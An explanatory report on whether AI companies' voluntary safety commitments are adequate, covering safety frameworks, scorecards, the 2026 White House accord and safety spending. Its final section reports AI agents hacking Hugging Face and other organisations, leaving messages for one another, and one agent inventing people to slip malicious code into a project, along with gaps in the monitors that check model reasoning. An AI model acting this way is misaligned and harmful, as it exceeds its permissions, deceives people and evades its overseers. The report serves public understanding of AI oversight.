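# Is industry self-regulation of AI adequate, and how much do AI companies spend on safety?

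## What is industry self-regulation of AI, and what would make it adequate?

Under industry self-regulation of AI, companies write their own safety rules, apply them and check their own compliance, and they face no legal penalty for a breach. The rules cover, for example, which dangerous abilities a company will look for in a new model and what protections it will add before release. They matter most at the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, counts OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta as the best-resourced of these.

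Whether such rules are enough became an urgent public question in September 2026, after OpenAI found that its models had hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and an Anthropic employee resigned accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic's chief executive called for government regulation, while the heads of OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia argued that companies could safely pace the technology on their own. President Trump favored self-policing, and on 29 September six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety that he called "morally binding".

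### From a company policy to a statute

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, has studied self-regulation in consumer markets from advertising to toys. The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015) uses the term for groups of firms that agree to act in prescribed ways, under rules they decide themselves. Writers on AI tend to use it more loosely. *Beyond Training* (2026), for instance, also includes individual companies' policies, and describes enforcement through reputation, contracts and pressure between firms. Its definition excludes any scheme with accredited laboratories or independent auditors. A simpler test is whether any company faces a legal penalty for breaking the rules. If none does, the arrangement is self-regulation, even if the companies have invited outside scrutiny.

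The form of self-regulation with the least outside involvement is a single company's safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. One example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic wrote and can rewrite. Several companies can also make a joint pledge, as leading developers did with their voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023. An industry body goes a little further because it is a lasting organization. The main one in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, through which developers share safety practices, but it has no power to fine its members.

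A government can encourage self-regulation without turning it into government regulation. The OECD, using a term from the policy scholars Bartle and Vass, calls self-regulation "facilitated" when a state openly supports it but no statute backs it. The September accord seems to fit that label well. The president convened the signatories and praised the result, but, as Outlook India explained, the document lacks the force of federal law and sets no penalties.

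Under co-regulation, the industry writes or runs the rules and a government requires, approves or enforces them. The government usually does this through a law that refers to or endorses a code of practice, according to the OECD's *Regulatory Alternatives* (2002). The nearest AI example is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), companies did much to shape the code, the EU's AI Act relies on such codes to turn broad requirements into concrete obligations, and public authorities enforce them.

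Finally, legislators can impose a duty by statute, whether or not companies agree to it. The AI Act is a statute, so the code of practice operates within one, but AI providers still have considerable discretion over how to interpret their obligations. There are no sharp divisions between self-regulation and statute, and rules can move from one towards the other. The American toy industry's association wrote a safety standard in 1976, and according to the OECD, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission made that standard's successor mandatory in 2012. AI safety frameworks have similarly become mandatory in California, where a law known as SB 53 requires large developers to publish one.

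### Four tests of adequacy

The OECD concluded that the success of a self-regulation scheme depends on the strength of the commitments, the share of the industry that joins, how far members adhere, and what happens to those who do not. Those factors need some adapting for AI, where outsiders have unusual trouble seeing what a company does. The four tests below fold the OECD's points about strength and membership into one and add a separate test for outside checking:

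1. Coverage: the rules address the serious risks, and they apply to the companies able to cause them.
2. Follow-through: companies keep to the rules when doing so is costly.
3. Checking: people outside the company can find out whether it kept to them.
4. Consequences: a company that breaks the rules suffers for it.

The OECD's list is based on 23 case studies, which drew on material from governments, businesses and others. Most of the schemes had not been independently evaluated, and the case studies left out areas where self-regulation had failed. The list is therefore a reasonable guide to what to look for, but much weaker evidence that a scheme with these features will work. Lawmakers have arrived at similar conditions, though. An annex to a 2009 EU directive on the design of energy-related products, *Self-regulation (referred to in Article 17)*, has nine criteria for judging industry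 schemes, including representativeness, quantified and staged objectives, and monitoring and reporting.

Coverage can fail because the rules are too weak, or because the rules are strong but some of the firms that matter stay out. The OECD warns that an industry scheme sometimes has to be watered down before enough firms will support it. Firms that stay out avoid the cost of compliance and still benefit if the scheme keeps formal regulation away. The small number of frontier developers helps, because a few firms can manage an agreement more easily than hundreds can. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the September accord, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The signatories include all the developers on Epoch AI's list, but no Chinese developer. The OECD advises that high coverage and compliance become more critical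 as the potential harm becomes more serious. A scheme that is adequate for misleading advertisements might be quite inadequate for a model that can break into computer networks.

It is hard to judge whether a company will keep its safety commitments until they conflict with its commercial interests, such as when a rule would delay a product while a rival ships, or would tie up computing power that the company wants for something else. A promise to test models before release reveals little about a company that would have tested them anyway. In another industry, British payday lenders adopted standards in 2012, but a government survey the next year found that they had not fully followed them and that the industry had failed to regulate itself effectively. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that AI laboratories also revise their commitments unilaterally. A company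 can therefore stay in formal compliance by loosening a rule shortly before it would bind, so judging compliance requires checking how the commitments have changed as well as what the company has done.

The payday case also shows why checking should be a separate requirement, since the failure came to light because a government department asked borrowers about it and published what it found. The April 2026 analysis found that self-reporting without external verification was the only accountability mechanism behind the AI laboratories' voluntary commitments. Companies have since promised more. The September accord provides for outside auditors and for board committees to review their reports. That month, Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access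 comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The value of that promise will depend on what the evaluators may see and publish.

Self-regulation relies mostly on the threat of losing customers, investors or staff, rather than on fines. But the schemes in the OECD's collection that look firmest tend to have a public authority behind them. The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body in the United States, can refer an advertiser that ignores its recommendations to the Federal Trade Commission. In financial services, some governments require companies to join a scheme to hold an operating licence, which the government can revoke. The White House accord has no comparable backing, so a company that doesn't fix a problem found by an auditor faces no government penalty under it.

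These are tests of whether self-regulation protects people. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* applies another standard, whether voluntary governance meets the conditions that political theory sets for legitimate authority. It rates the laboratories' commitments as "failing" on four of six dimensions and "strained" on the other two. That is a serious charge but a somewhat different one, because a company could in principle keep everyone safe and still have no right to make the decision by itself.

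### Why spending is part of the question

A company can publish strict-sounding rules at almost no cost, but the resources it spends on safety can't be used for anything else. Spending is also one of the few signs of a company's priorities that anyone can measure. This is especially true of spending on compute, the specialised chips, data centres and electricity needed to train AI models and run them for customers. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reported that compute is Anthropic's largest expense, based on the prospectus for the company's planned stock-market listing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic said in the same filing that all its workloads share a single pool of compute and that customers want more than it has. When Anthropic uses chip time for safety research, it therefore can't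 sell that time or use it to train a stronger model.

Broadly, AI companies use compute either to run finished models for customers, called external inference, or for R&D, meaning research, experiments and training. Much R&D compute does not directly produce a product. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about $5 billion of R&D compute in 2024, and that only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to scaling experiments, generating artificial training data, basic research and similar work.

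At the companies with usable figures, R&D takes the larger part:

| Company and period | R&D compute | Serving customers | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 (Epoch AI) | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 (Tom's Hardware) | at least $5.93 billion | $2.38 billion, plus up to $0.64 billion for free access | at least 66% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 (Epoch AI) | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
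| Z.ai, first half of 2025 (Epoch AI) | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese developers, come from their own listing documents. Epoch AI pieced together the 2025 figures for Anthropic from press reports and calls them somewhat speculative, and the R&D figure for 2026 is the outlet's estimate from the prospectus. The split matters because a safety share, meaning safety work divided by some stated total, depends on which total is used. If a company used two thirds of its compute for R&D and gave 10% of that to safety, its safety share would be 10% of R&D compute but a little under 7% of all compute.

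The fraction's numerator, safety work, is harder to define. Safety work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems behave as intended, resist misuse or be better understood, while capability work is meant to make them more able. Much work does both. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer to use and easier to sell. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary is too fuzzy for any classification to track what actually improves capabilities, and they would rather label harmless work as capability work than miss work that improves capabilities.

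Some work improves both safety and capabilities, and estimates of safety work differ in how they classify it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal for companies to publish how they divide their compute, Dean and Larsen (2026) count anything with a positive effect on capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety. When Anthropic published a figure in September 2026, it counted work that advanced both aims equally as capability work, as Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. A project that mainly served safety but also made the model noticeably more able would presumably be safety work for Anthropic and capability work for Dean and Larsen. Safeguard classifiers, the automated monitors that look for misuse, also serve safety, but Dean and Larsen put them in a category separate from R&D, so a figure for safety's share of R&D compute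 would leave them out.

Even with a perfectly drawn boundary, spending figures would have a larger limitation, because they measure effort rather than results. The public has an interest in whether models do what people intend, whether safeguards stop misuse, and whether fewer people come to harm. A company might spend heavily on a method that fails, or prevent a serious accident with a cheap fix. Compute is an incomplete measure even of effort, because some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. Anthropic attached this caveat to its own figure, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A rising share is also ambiguous, since it could mean that managers care more about safety or that their newest models are harder to control.

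Of the four tests, spending mainly helps to judge follow-through, since it gives some idea of what a company will give up for safety. It shows little about whether the rules cover the right risks, and nothing about what happens after a breach. Spending figures also need checking, because once the published share spent on safety affects a company's reputation, its staff have a reason to relabel capability work as safety work. Dean and Larsen include this kind of misclassification among the attacks that worry them most. They want a third-party auditor to verify the numbers, and they want companies to publish them through a channel with penalties for misreporting.

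## What have AI companies promised, and have they kept their promises?

AI companies have made most of their safety promises in two agreements with the White House, one set of international commitments, and the frameworks that each company writes for itself. An industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, helps some companies carry them out. The companies have kept many of the promises that were easy to keep and visible to outsiders, such as publishing what their models can do. The most demanding promise was to stop work on a model that they could not make safe, and several leading developers have since weakened or dropped it.

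| Arrangement | Companies | Main promise | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | Test models, guard them against theft, report on them publicly | Nobody |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | 4 at first, 6 by May 2024 | Share safety practices and information about risks | The members themselves |
| Company safety frameworks, from September 2023 | Each company for itself | Test for dangerous abilities and add protections to match | Mainly the company |
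| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first | Publish a safety framework, and stop if it cannot contain the risk | Nobody |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 | Set up four layers of controls and audits | An auditor that each company picks |

None of these arrangements sets a penalty for a breach, although California law now attaches some duties to the frameworks.

### The White House commitments of 2023

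In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, among them Nvidia and IBM, signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

1. have people inside and outside the company attack models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming;
2. share information about risks with governments and with one another;
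3. protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. mark AI-made audio and images so that people can recognise them;
6. report publicly on what their models can do and where they fail;
7. research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The promises covered fewer models than the list suggests. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September version only to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Read literally, both allowed a company to release a weaker model without keeping any of the promises. The commitments were to last until regulation on the same issues came into force. Nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept them. They also included no budget, unlike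 OpenAI's separate pledge in July to put 20% of the compute it had secured into research on controlling superintelligent AI.

The fullest check came two years later, when Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) published *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the text. For instance, the promise to protect model weights became three questions about whether the company has cybersecurity practices for the weights, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to the staff who need it. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point if those documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes. The two researchers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and the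 whole team settled the others by discussion.

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed less than six months before the cut-off. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which is good practice but also helps with marketing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. Only Google and Inflection got the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with misuse.

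Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the individual scores described there average 17%.) Eleven companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, and only Anthropic described a programme against insider threats. If the scores reflect real practice, this is a serious weakness, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Some of the zeros mean little because several signatories largely do not develop their own models, and Wang and colleagues think the White House should not have asked every company for the same commitments.

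A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a promise, so the company may have kept it without publishing evidence. Apart from the reporting commitment, the companies never promised to publish proof, and they have good reason to say little about how they protect their model weights.

The method can also make companies look better than they are. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-made content, but many of them make no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The 53% is probably best understood as the share of promises that an outsider could confirm were kept, if the promises are interpreted fairly generously.

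The scores also can't show how much the companies would have done without signing anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the September group, even though both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the commitments partly describe what those companies were already doing. The researchers recommend that signatories publish a report, perhaps six months after signing, on what they did for each promise and whether it was new.

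### Seoul and the Frontier Model Forum

The next joint promises dealt more directly with catastrophe. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai). They came from a wider range of countries than the signatories of either White House agreement.

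Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company would set thresholds at which the risk from a model became intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below a threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The 2023 commitments had named no circumstances in which a company would stop.

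Letting each company choose its own thresholds weakened the commitments. The text asked signatories to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing the risks, so a company could comply by saying they play none. The governments had no power under the commitments to reject a poor framework or penalise a company that published none. Two years later, the quality of signatories' frameworks varied widely. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), reviewers gave Anthropic a B- for its safety framework, Z.ai a D- and Mistral an F.

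The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing the industry has to a body that could reduce such differences. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It publishes technical reports on how to implement safety frameworks and gives its members a way to share information about risks. Its six members had the six highest scores in the study of the 2023 commitments, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

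The study can't show whether Forum membership explains that gap. The members are also among the largest developers, with more staff to write documentation and more public attention to their safety work, and all six were among the first seven companies to sign in 2023. Membership probably helps companies share technical practice, but the Forum answers to its members, so it is unlikely to announce that one of them has broken a promise.

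### Safety frameworks and their revisions

The companies' detailed promises are in their own frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. Under this policy, Anthropic tests a model for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or copying itself without human help. The results determine the model's AI Safety Level, and each higher level requires stricter protections against misuse and theft. Anthropic promised that if its models improved faster than its protections, it would pause training or delay release until the protections caught up. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework use different terms but follow the same basic plan.

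The plan depends on measurements that are hard to make. Anthropic's first version defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, found several problems with this definition. Anthropic gave no rigorous justification for its numerical thresholds. The definition also leaves out disasters that a model contributes to only indirectly, and several models that each tested as safe might together cause a disaster. Failing to find a dangerous ability through red-teaming also doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

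Kasirzadeh also pointed out that the policy had no way to hold the company accountable for assigning a model too low a level. The same company runs the tests, interprets the results and bears the cost of any delay they require. Even a promise to stop therefore depends on the company's own judgement about whether a model has crossed the threshold.

The companies have since changed some of their commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. The revisions at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ, but each company strengthened some provisions and loosened others.

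In May 2025, days before Anthropic first applied the protections of its third safety level to a model, it slightly narrowed the security standard for that level. The standard no longer had to stop insiders with standing access to the systems that process the model's weights. Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause whenever its protections fell behind. That change came in version 3.0 of the policy, which separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Some of the strictest protections are now in the industry-wide part.

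Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors continued. In place of its earlier, stronger promise to stop, the company promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a roadmap of safety goals. The evaluation group METR has since reviewed one of the reports. Outsiders can learn more from a risk report than from a safety level, but a report doesn't oblige the company to act on the risks it describes.

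OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, barred it from releasing a model that still posed more than "medium" risk after safeguards, and from further developing one that posed more than "high" risk. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if it first confirms that the risks have changed, announces the adjustment publicly, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

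In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework's list of tracked dangers, saying its usage rules were a better place to deal with it. It also added some dangers to study, such as models deliberately doing badly on tests, but without the firm requirements that apply to biological or cyber risks.

Google DeepMind attached a broader condition in the February 2025 version of its framework. It described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, and its own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. It reasoned that certain safeguards do society much less good if a rival offers equally dangerous abilities without them. In September 2025 it extended the framework to models that could manipulate people on a large scale and models that might interfere with attempts to direct or shut them down. That version covers more risks than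 the original, even if the promise to act on them is less firm.

The companies' reasoning has some merit. If a dangerous ability is freely available from one developer, a second developer that withholds it loses customers and may prevent little harm. But the argument is weaker for some protections than for others. Securing a model's weights protects that model from theft whatever rivals do, and a model that escapes its developer's control is dangerous even if no competitor has one like it. Also, when several leading companies make their safeguards depend on what the others do, the least careful developer can give the rest a reason to relax theirs.

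Companies sometimes stop work even when no rule requires it. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the September 2026 accord. But such decisions are at the company's discretion, and if a company decides to go ahead, outsiders have no earlier commitment to judge it against.

### How outsiders grade the companies

The AI Safety Index assesses whether what companies do is good enough, whereas the study of the 2023 commitments checked whether they had done what they said. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a think tank known for a 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. For the summer 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, according to the institute's summary and NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety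 Measures, Report Warns*. They used public data, along with information that the companies provided.

| Company | Overall, summer 2026 | Overall, winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ | D | C- | D+ | F |
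| Z.ai | D- | D | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | not graded | F | F | F |

Of the eight companies that had been graded before, four got a lower grade and only Meta got a higher one. Companies got their lowest marks for existential safety, which concerns the danger of losing control of AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. The reviewers called the industry's efforts there "entirely inadequate", though they acknowledged some constructive attempts. Companies did better at information sharing, where Anthropic got a B+ and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a B-. As with the 2023 commitments, the leading companies are better at publishing information than at taking steps that might slow them down.

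Mistral objected that the index is built around a developer's control over its own model, so it doesn't suit a company that releases open models, which anyone can download and modify. The objection has some merit for particular indicators, since a company can't monitor how strangers use a copy on their own computers. It is less convincing as a defence of Mistral's overall grade. A company that can't recall a model after release arguably has more reason to test it beforehand, and Meta, which has a long record of open releases, came fourth.

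Missing information also makes the grades hard to interpret. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, and they took the bottom four places. They may be less careful, or they may have lost marks for work they never described, and we can't tell which from the grades alone. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely a company's models perform in use. The institute's views also affect the grades. Reviewers who give great weight to the loss of control over AI will mark the whole industry down on it, and a reader who thinks that danger remote has reason to discount those scores.

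OpenAI could score 83% on the 2023 commitments and still get a C on the index, because a company can keep most of a modest set of promises and fall well short of what safety experts want. The index is more relevant to whether self-regulation is adequate, but it relies much more on its graders' judgement, whereas Wang and colleagues could cite a document for each point they awarded on the commitments.

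The third major scorecard, Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, measures only disclosure. Its researchers score developers on 100 indicators, which range from the data and compute used to build a model to its abilities, risks and effects on society. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM led with 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. The companies disclosed least about their training data, their compute, and how people use their models after release.

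The fall from 58 to 40 somewhat overstates the change in behaviour, because the researchers also revised the indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. A high score doesn't prove that a company is safe, as IBM's first place suggests. IBM doesn't develop the most capable models, and it gives up less by being open about how it builds its own. Still, low transparency limits every other kind of checking. The Stanford team's method inspired the study of the 2023 commitments, and in both projects outsiders could score only what companies chose to reveal.

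### The White House accord of September 2026

Three years after the first White House commitments, six companies signed a new accord. The Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* gives its full title as *White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*, and news reports have called it by either half of that title. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.

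The industry largely wrote the Trump AI accord. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the idea and circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the companies agreed to it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gathered support among the guests. Microsoft's leaders and Amazon's founder attended the lunch, but neither company signed, although both had made the 2023 commitments and belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

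The accord commits each company to four layers of controls and audits, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and in use. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and it asks companies to ensure that models do not hack into technical systems.
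2. An internal checking team. Staff with the necessary authority make sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. A board committee. Independent directors oversee the whole arrangement, receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

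The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards and accepted that it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

This is a sensible way to manage risk inside a company. Safety staff who answer only to the people releasing the model are easy to overrule, and a board committee gives them and the auditor someone else to report problems to. The accord also addresses a gap in the 2023 commitments, which did not provide for anyone to check a company's work as a whole.

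Its main weakness is that the auditor assesses whether the controls operate as intended, and the company decides what it intends. An auditor could truthfully pass a company whose monitoring works as designed but misses the worst risks. The first layer calls for "robust" controls, but the accord doesn't define the word, set the kind of thresholds the companies accepted at Seoul, or name circumstances in which a company must hold a model back.

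The accord also leaves the auditor's role vague. It doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) pointed out in *Schellman CEO*. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it excludes the serious risks. Desai has a commercial interest in stricter rules because Schellman sells such assessments.

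Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord specifies no common auditor or testing method, so two companies' results may not be comparable. According to Business Today's *Trump’s AI push*, companies may also decide whether to publish the findings. The public could therefore know that an audit took place without knowing what the auditor found.

The Associated Press reported that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had promised them before. Compliance with those steps will therefore be little evidence that the new promises changed the companies' behavior. The outside audit and the board committee may be better evidence, at least at companies that had neither.

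The accord sets no penalty, but the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, which favours the accord, mentions the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break their public promises. The commission already polices deceptive claims by businesses, so it would not need a new AI law. But it would have to show that a company had misled people, and the accord's broad wording would make that difficult. The commission could easily pursue a company that hired no auditor, but it would find it much harder to pursue one that hired a friendly auditor or called weak controls robust.

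The White House accord covers only American companies. A separate declaration from November 2026, the Paris call for AI safety and security, has wider international support. Ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Canada's Cohere, signed it along with six governments, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warning of problems, and shut systems down when things go wrong. The shutdown promise is more concrete than any promise to stop in the White House accord, though it applies to systems that have already failed. Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments have not signed the declaration, and it isn't clear how anyone will enforce it.

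The White House accord originally had no timetable. On 3 December 2026, its signatories met the administration's AI task force and agreed on the first dates, reported in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The deadline for the board committee's first review is softer. The companies "will aim to" hold it by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

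These dates make it possible for the first time to say that a company has missed a step. But they are mostly for setting things up, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The deadline for hiring an auditor is also a month before the deadline for the minimum standards. That could be useful if auditors help make the standards stricter, but an auditor who helps write them would then be checking its own work, which is one of the conflicts Desai warned about. In early December none of the deadlines had passed, so the companies had yet to show whether they would meet them.

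The promise to develop shared standards has produced a more tangible result. OpenAI published log-perplexity figures for its models, which measure how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. Lower numbers mean better predictions. The newsletter thezvi reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, linked the proposal to the accord. Publishing the figures put OpenAI at a disadvantage by giving competitors a clearer view of its progress.

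The figures track how capable models are becoming, which might help companies agree on limits, but they do not measure whether a model is safe. They also exclude gains from later stages of training, and are directly comparable only if companies test on the same text and divide it into units in the same way. Microsoft did both and published a figure for its own model, although it had not signed the accord. Anthropic had signed but had not published a figure, and thezvi suggested that securities rules might make publishing one difficult before 14 December, when the quiet period around its stock-market listing ends.

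## What did AI companies do when their own models caused incidents in 2026?

The accord followed a summer in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems. Slowing down would lose these companies money and perhaps their lead, so their response is a good test of whether they will restrain themselves against their own interests. They did to some extent. Both companies paused some training, OpenAI withheld a model it had planned to launch, and Anthropic delayed the start of its next one. But several of these steps came only after models had hacked other organisations, and each company decided for itself when it had done enough.

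### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with their safeguards reduced to show their full ability. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves with software tools. Some got stuck on tasks that may have had no solution and looked for the answers by breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets.

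Most of the following dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

- Late May: an OpenAI team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another. The leaders who handled the next stage did not grasp how much this mattered.
- 5 July: after agents had knocked out an internal service, OpenAI opened a security investigation. It then repaired the service and resumed the tests.
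- 10 to 12 July: agents entered Hugging Face's systems and took limited private data.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and attributed it to an autonomous AI system.
- 19 July: an alert at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity. By then agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network.
- 20 July: OpenAI's investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face.
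- 21 July: OpenAI publicly admitted that its models were responsible.

The damage was fairly small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with public models. OpenAI (2026) later said its models had also got into four accounts on four other services.

OpenAI quickly admitted what had happened once it understood it. On 26 August it published a technical report, the same day that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, released their own investigation. But the victim had detected and announced the break-in first, and OpenAI had missed warning signs for about seven weeks before that.

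OpenAI had also built monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. They might have prevented the breach, but OpenAI didn't run them on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face. That estimate is somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

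The New York Times reported that staff had warned executives months earlier about poor monitoring during training, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest, and it extended monitoring to tests like this one only after the breach.

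### Anthropic's incidents and the British test

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The earliest incident occurred in April, according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but an outside contractor had left the test environment connected.

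Anthropic deserves credit for this disclosure, since nobody else appears to have noticed the incidents. Anthropic said it also gave METR an initial eight weeks to investigate, with wide access to records and permission for employees to share confidential information. But its regular checks had missed the incidents for months, and it found them only because a rival had been publicly embarrassed.

Days later, on 4 August, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported another case, from tests of the hacking ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, then one of Anthropic's strongest models. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The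 attempt failed, and investigators found no real-world harm.

The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their cyber safeguards, so these numbers don't show how often an ordinary customer would see such behaviour. They are more useful as evidence of how the models behave without those safeguards.

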